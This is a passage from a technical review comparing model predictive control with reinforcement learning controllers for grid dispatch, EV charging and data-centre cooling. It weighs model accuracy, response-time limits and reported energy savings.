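Like a predictive filter, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan ahead at every step, but it minimises the cost directly instead of staying close to a learned policy's proposal. Constraints are part of the planning problem. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for scheduling work in data centres, includes an MPC planner with hard limits on temperature and capacity, and other limits that it may exceed at a penalty.

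For the ten cars, MPC with hourly steps solves a linear programme with 40 unknowns, one for each car in each hour. If the prices and departure times are known, it finds the cheapest schedule that meets every limit, so no learning is needed. Su and colleagues likewise recommend model-based methods when the parameters are well known, and for core grid dispatch, where even occasional violations are unacceptable.

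The case for learning is stronger when the grid model takes a long time to solve. Operators often require a grid to survive the loss of any single component, so checking a network with 1,000 lines means considering 1,000 line outages as well as normal operation. Su and colleagues say that some emergency controls have to respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds. A trained neural network produces an action almost immediately, but a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step can use up much of the time saved. Su and colleagues advise against using safe reinforcement learning at all for relay protection, which must isolate a fault within milliseconds.

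Learning also helps when a good model is expensive or unavailable. Luo and colleagues chose learning because MPC would require creating, validating and maintaining a detailed physical model of each building. Zhan and colleagues make a similar argument about the shifting temperatures in a server room. However, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that MPC has already worked in data-centre chiller plants, and that operators are reluctant to trust a black box with critical equipment.

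The energy savings do not settle this dispute, because Luo and colleagues compared their method with a rule-based controller, not with MPC. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports a power saving of up to 28%, also against rule-based control. Luo and colleagues' method is also similar in structure to MPC. It predicts the consequences of many actions, discards those that would break a limit and usually picks the remaining action predicted to use the least energy. The main difference is that it learned to make these predictions from the building's own data.

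Several designs combine learning with a physical model. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), for instance, uses a thermodynamic model as a safety layer around a learning agent. The physical model matters most in rare conditions. The training data for a policy trained on ordinary weather includes little about severe storms, but an optimiser with an accurate network model can calculate the flows for a combination of outages that has never happened.
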